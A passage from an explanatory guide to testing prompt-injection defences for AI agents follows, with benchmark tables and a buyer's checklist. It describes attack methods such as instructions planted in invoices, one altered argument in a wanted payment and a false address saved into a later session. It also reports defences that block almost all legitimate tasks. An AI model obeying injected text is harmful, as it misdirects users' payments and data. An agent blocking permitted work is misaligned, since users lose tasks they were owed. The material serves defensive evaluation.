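The last test needs at least two sessions, because an assistant that had saved the false address would pass any test that ended after the first session. The rest of the procedure has five steps.

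1. Run each task without attacks, once with no defences and once with all of them. The drop in completed tasks is the cost in utility.
2. Run the tasks again under attack. Record separately whether the assistant finished the user's task and whether any of the four harms occurred.
3. Test each layer alone, then all the layers together, then all of them with one left out.
4. Let the testers study the defences and revise their attacks after each failure, up to a stated number of attempts.
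5. Report the attack success rate per attempt and per scenario, for each harm.

Step 2 needs two records because an attack can succeed without disturbing the user's task. *SecPO* (2026), a study of training models to resist injection, covers 140 successful attacks on one benchmark. The agent also finished the user's task in 75 of them. AgentDojo's figures for utility under attack exclude such runs, but those in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) include them.

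Arithmetic can't replace step 3. Suppose a classifier misses 50% of attacks and an action reviewer misses 10%. If the misses were independent, 5% of attacks would get past both. But an attack that reads like ordinary work may be hard for both to recognise. If the classifier also misses everything the reviewer misses, 10% get through, and the classifier has added nothing. With miss rates m₁ and m₂, all we know in advance is that

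share missed by both ≤ min(m₁, m₂)

False alarms add up across layers. Two layers that each interrupt 5% of harmless tasks will together interrupt between 5% and 10%. Testing the defence with one layer removed at a time, as PACE's designers did with its two checks, shows which layers stop enough attacks to justify their false alarms.

The word "adaptive" in step 4 has two meanings, which He and colleagues distinguish. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, and an iterative-adaptive attacker watches what the agent does and revises the attack. A company should give its testers both advantages, because Nasr and colleagues found that detectors that scored well on fixed attacks failed against tailored ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, also concluded from its first experiments on agent hijacking that evaluations need to be adaptive.

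The report should also state the testers' budget. In *SecPO*, training a Qwen model to resist injection raised the average number of queries needed for a successful attack from 109 to 227, and the average cost from $5.92 to $34.90. A cost of $35 would deter few criminals seeking a company's bank details. The number of queries may be a bigger obstacle, because an attacker with no copy of the assistant to practise on would have to send about 227 emails to the same mailbox.

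### What AgentDojo leaves out

AgentDojo's tasks are short, averaging about 3.5 steps, and an agent can usually plan them from the request alone. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of the 97 tasks require a change of plan, the count that Xiang and colleagues cite. A defence that failed all six would lose only about six percentage points of utility.

That count depends on the definition. Costa and colleagues' broader category covers far more tasks, and FIDES lost utility on them. AgentDojo can therefore reveal lost utility in some rigid defences, but it is much less likely to do so for a defence that works from a fixed plan.

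AgentDojo also contains few instructions from outsiders that the agent should follow. On a real shopping site, the checkout page may have an instruction to log in first. An agent that ignores every outside instruction can't finish the purchase, but ignoring them barely lowers its AgentDojo score.

Another weakness is that in most benchmarks the attacker wants a tool call that has little to do with the user's task, which makes the call easy to recognise. Xiang and colleagues point out that a real attacker might change just one argument in a call the user wanted, so that the agent transfers $1,000 instead of $100. *CounterSteer* (2026) measures such attacks separately. Those that arrived in web pages succeeded 81% to 100% of the time against undefended models. Of the defences tested, only SecAlign, which retrains the model, solved the problem, and none of those that work while the model is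 running did. The forged payment date is an attack of this kind, so a defence could stop every attack on AgentDojo and do nothing about the third harm in the company's list.

AgentDojo is too hard on defences in one respect, because it puts injected text in the main body of an honest person's web page, where an outsider could not normally write. Li and colleagues let web attackers write only in the advertising banner. For the invoice assistant, however, AgentDojo's assumption that attackers can write in the main body is realistic, because whoever sends an invoice writes all of it.

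### Secure because nothing gets done

AgentDyn, which appeared in February 2026, has 60 tasks in shopping, code management and daily life, which take about seven steps on average. Every task requires the agent to change its plan along the way and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The table shows results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks succeeding |
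|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI-v2 (filter) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (filter) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Tool Filter (tools chosen at the start) | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL (fixed plan) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent (policy that can change) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT (plan with approved changes) | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
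| Meta SecAlign (trained model) | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but it completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main results because its plans were fixed. Tool Filter failed for a similar reason. It removed tools that seemed unnecessary at first but turned out to be essential.

The ProtectAI-v2 and PIGuard filters treated helpful instructions as attacks and blocked nearly everything. A third filter, Prompt Guard 2, did no damage when there was no attack, but whenever it detected an injection, it discarded the whole tool result, including the information the agent needed. A test of utility without attacks would have missed this problem. Even so, more than a quarter of the attacks succeeded against Prompt Guard 2.

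Progent's result is the most disappointing because Progent is designed to update its policy. Li and colleagues found that it had trouble assigning permissions when there were many tools, and that its mistakes built up over long tasks until it blocked almost everything useful. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed 25% of tasks, about half the undefended rate, so the quality of the model that writes the policy seems to matter.

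These results understate how well defences that rely on asking the user would work. Agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation, so the researchers instructed them to finish every task without it. A company whose staff can answer agents' questions would also want to measure the share of consequential actions an agent can take without human approval while remaining secure, as Kolluri and colleagues propose.

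AgentDyn is weaker evidence about security than about utility. By default, it delivers every attack in one well-known format, and Li and colleagues admit that their attacks are fairly weak against the latest models. They focused on older models partly because newer ones have probably been trained on that format. Even so, attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign 9.0% of the time on AgentDyn, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo.

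### Two system-level defences on INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents that do long software jobs through a command line. It combines 40 tasks with 56 attacks and covers 19 models. With no defence, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, according to a language model that judged each run.

They also tested versions of Progent and CaMeL, using 200 combinations of task and attack for each model and each defence.

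| Model | No defence | CaMeL-style control | Adapted Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Neither defence clearly reduced the attack success rate for any model. The only change too large to put down to chance was an increase for Sonnet 4.6 with Progent. Progent also reduced task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with figures.

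Nguyen and colleagues warn that these very poor results apply only to their own adaptations of two well-regarded designs, Progent and CaMeL. Progent normally checks a named tool and its arguments. In INFUSE, the agent has a single tool that runs any shell command, so the researchers had to break each command into parts and compare those with a list. They did not port CaMeL's planner or quarantined model. They kept its principle that the policy comes only from the user's request and applied it to commands.

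The scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit. The judge counts an attack as successful if it influenced the agent's actions or decisions, and the matching instructions for human reviewers include failed attempts. If the agent tries to send out a file and the policy blocks the command, the judge can still record a success for the attacker. This is a reasonable way to score a model, but a policy is meant to stop commands the model has already issued, so a test of a policy should count the files that left the system.

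The increase for Sonnet 4.6 is also suspicious, because a gate that only refuses commands shouldn't make a model easier to hijack. In the main INFUSE results, a spending cap cut that model's runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues say its low attack success rate there does not indicate robustness. If the cap also ended many of the undefended runs in this comparison, the 6.5% baseline is too low.

Two conclusions hold despite these doubts. A company that installs "Progent" or "CaMeL" can't assume it will get the published results, because the protection depends on how well the installed version fits the agent's tools. An agent with an unrestricted shell is also much harder to control by policy than the invoice assistant, which has a few narrow tools.

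### Changing one thing at a time

A comparison shows the effect of a defence only if nothing else changed. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models published in October to build an adaptive test method that isolates one variable at a time. To test a policy for the invoice assistant, for example, the company would repeat the same task with the same model, tools and attack, and change only the policy. If it upgraded the model in the same week, it couldn't tell which change had helped.

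It can be hard to keep everything except the defence fixed. In INFUSE, written warnings in the prompt appeared to cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. But for four of the five models, INFUSE tested the warnings on seven tasks, while most of the undefended runs covered up to ten, so some of the drop may come from the missing tasks. INFUSE avoided this problem with Progent and the CaMeL-style control by using identical cases with and without the defence.

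An attack's success also depends on the software around the model, often called the harness. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their own simple harness and replayed them in Claude Code or Codex, with the same model and task. Only 102 (22%) worked again. The change of harness probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because some of the original successes were partly luck and would have failed on a second try in any harness. Still, a success rate measured in one harness is a poor guide to the rate in another, so a company should test in the product it will use.

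Test results can also depend on which models the attacker was trained against. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, tried to hijack 85 recorded agent runs. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so the report advises caution in comparing Beam with other models. A low attack success rate might mean that Beam resists injection well, or only that Shade had less training against it.

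The judge needs checking as well. In a sample of 219 INFUSE runs that people also labelled, the single judging model missed 24 of the 60 attacks that people considered successful. The researchers had deliberately included many disputed cases, so its usual miss rate is probably lower. The majority vote of three judging models caught about 95%. Ordinary software can detect most of the invoice assistant's harms without a judge, by inspecting the mail server and calendar.

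### When more attacks teach less

Sellers sometimes boast that they have tested or trained an agent on thousands of successful attacks. The November 2026 PIPETTE study by He and colleagues gives a reason to ask how different those attacks were. They used two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on AgentDyn. They trained each model on the attacks that had worked, then tested it on 40 AgentDojo cases with three kinds of attack left out of its training. The table shows in how many of the 40 cases the most successful of the three worked against each trained agent.

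| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (4,282 attacks) | 19 (7,132 attacks) |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct runs | 6 (4,282 attacks) | 5 (7,132 attacks) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (1,671 attacks) | 11 (1,783 attacks) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying correct runs | 6 (1,671 attacks) | 8 (1,783 attacks) |

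In the first row, the larger collection produced the weaker defence. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the 40 cases were hard, chosen because simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore don't measure performance on ordinary tasks.

The larger collection did worse in three of the four rows, which is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that it makes the defence worse. The gap is eight cases in the first row and only one or two in the others, and the two Llama collections are nearly the same size. Even the gap of eight could be luck. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten between equally robust agents. The agent that lost 19 cases also completed more ordinary tasks (60.8% against 54.6%),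 so some of the other agent's robustness may come from acting less often.

The proposed explanation is convincing, though. An automated attacker that is rewarded for each success gets no extra reward for finding a second trick once it has one that works. RL-Hammer and PISmith include incentives for variety, but these measure differences in wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick.

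To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They grouped the descriptions into strategies and scored, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies accounted for a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's attacks levelled off near 0.20, while the score for PISmith's stopped improving early and sometimes fell. PIPETTE's attacker, which earns an extra reward when an attack succeeds with a new strategy, reached about 0.60.

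A seller could truthfully quote either of two results for agents trained with PIPETTE's full method. Attackers that could revise their text over about 250 attempts succeeded in zero to four of the 40 hard cases. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average across AgentDojo, according to Zorz.

The invoice company can apply the same idea without machine learning. After a round of testing, someone can sort the successful attacks by how they worked and count a hundred versions of one trick as a single finding. The company should also keep some attack strategies out of any training or tuning, so the final test includes kinds of attack that are new to the defence.

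### What a perfect score can establish

In Anthropic's July tests of Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, attackers succeeded in none of 129 scenarios with auto mode on. Suppose that each scenario had the same chance p of being lost, independently of the others. The chance of losing none of n scenarios is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 129 scenarios, it is

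p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023

An agent with a true failure rate of 2.3% would still pass all 129 scenarios in a test one time in 20. When an agent passes every trial, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Independent trials with no successful attack | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
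| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of stacking defences, gives 8.8% for 40 runs because it uses the Wilson interval, a more cautious formula. It also notes that with 40 harmless runs, a single changed result moves utility by 2.5 percentage points. A test this short is therefore weak evidence that a defence doesn't reduce utility.

Counting attempts instead of scenarios makes the limit too low, because repeated attempts at one scenario are not independent trials. Anthropic's testers made ten attempts in each scenario, or 1,290 in total, and the same formula would give a limit of 0.23%. Benchmarks have the same problem. Li and colleagues produced AgentDyn's 560 attack cases by combining 60 tasks with 28 attackers' goals, so many cases share a task or a goal.

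The formula also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will face, and they almost never are. Researchers choose them, sometimes because they are hard. The INFUSE cases used to compare defences had an undefended attack success rate of 58.2%, about three times the average for the whole benchmark. A seller has the opposite incentive and could choose scenarios that its product handles well, and running more trials won't correct either bias.

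The company can fix part of this by drawing 300 of its own past invoices at random and planting attacks in copies of them. If no attack succeeds, the 1% limit applies to invoices like these and to attacks like the ones the testers wrote. The company can't randomly sample future attackers, who will choose the method most likely to work and repeat it once it works.

When testers find a successful attack and the company fixes the weakness, the testers need new cases to estimate how well the defence now works. The old cases are no longer independent evidence, because the company changed the defence to pass them, but they are still worth keeping to check that the weakness doesn't return.

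### Evidence to ask for

Before accepting a claim that an agent is protected, a buyer should ask for the following.

1. A list of the harms tested, including wrong values in legitimate actions and harm that appears only in a later session.
2. The exact product tested, with its model, harness, tools, permissions and safeguards, and the date. A change to any of these calls for a new test.
3. The share of tasks completed with and without the defence, both under attack and without attacks, on tasks that include changes of plan and helpful outside instructions.
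4. How often the agent stopped to ask a person, and what share of its consequential actions needed approval.
5. Results for each layer alone, for all of them together and with each one removed, all on identical cases.
6. What the testers knew about the defence, how many attempts they had, what they spent and whether they could revise their attacks.
7. The number of different strategies among the attacks, and which of them the developer had not used to build the defence.
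8. Success rates per attempt and per scenario, with the number of trials and the upper limit for any result of zero.
9. How the testers chose the scenarios, and whether any run ended early because of a cap on cost or steps.
10. How they decided that an attack had succeeded, and how often people agreed if a language model was the judge.
11. The attacks that succeeded, described well enough for the buyer to tell whether its own agent is exposed to them.
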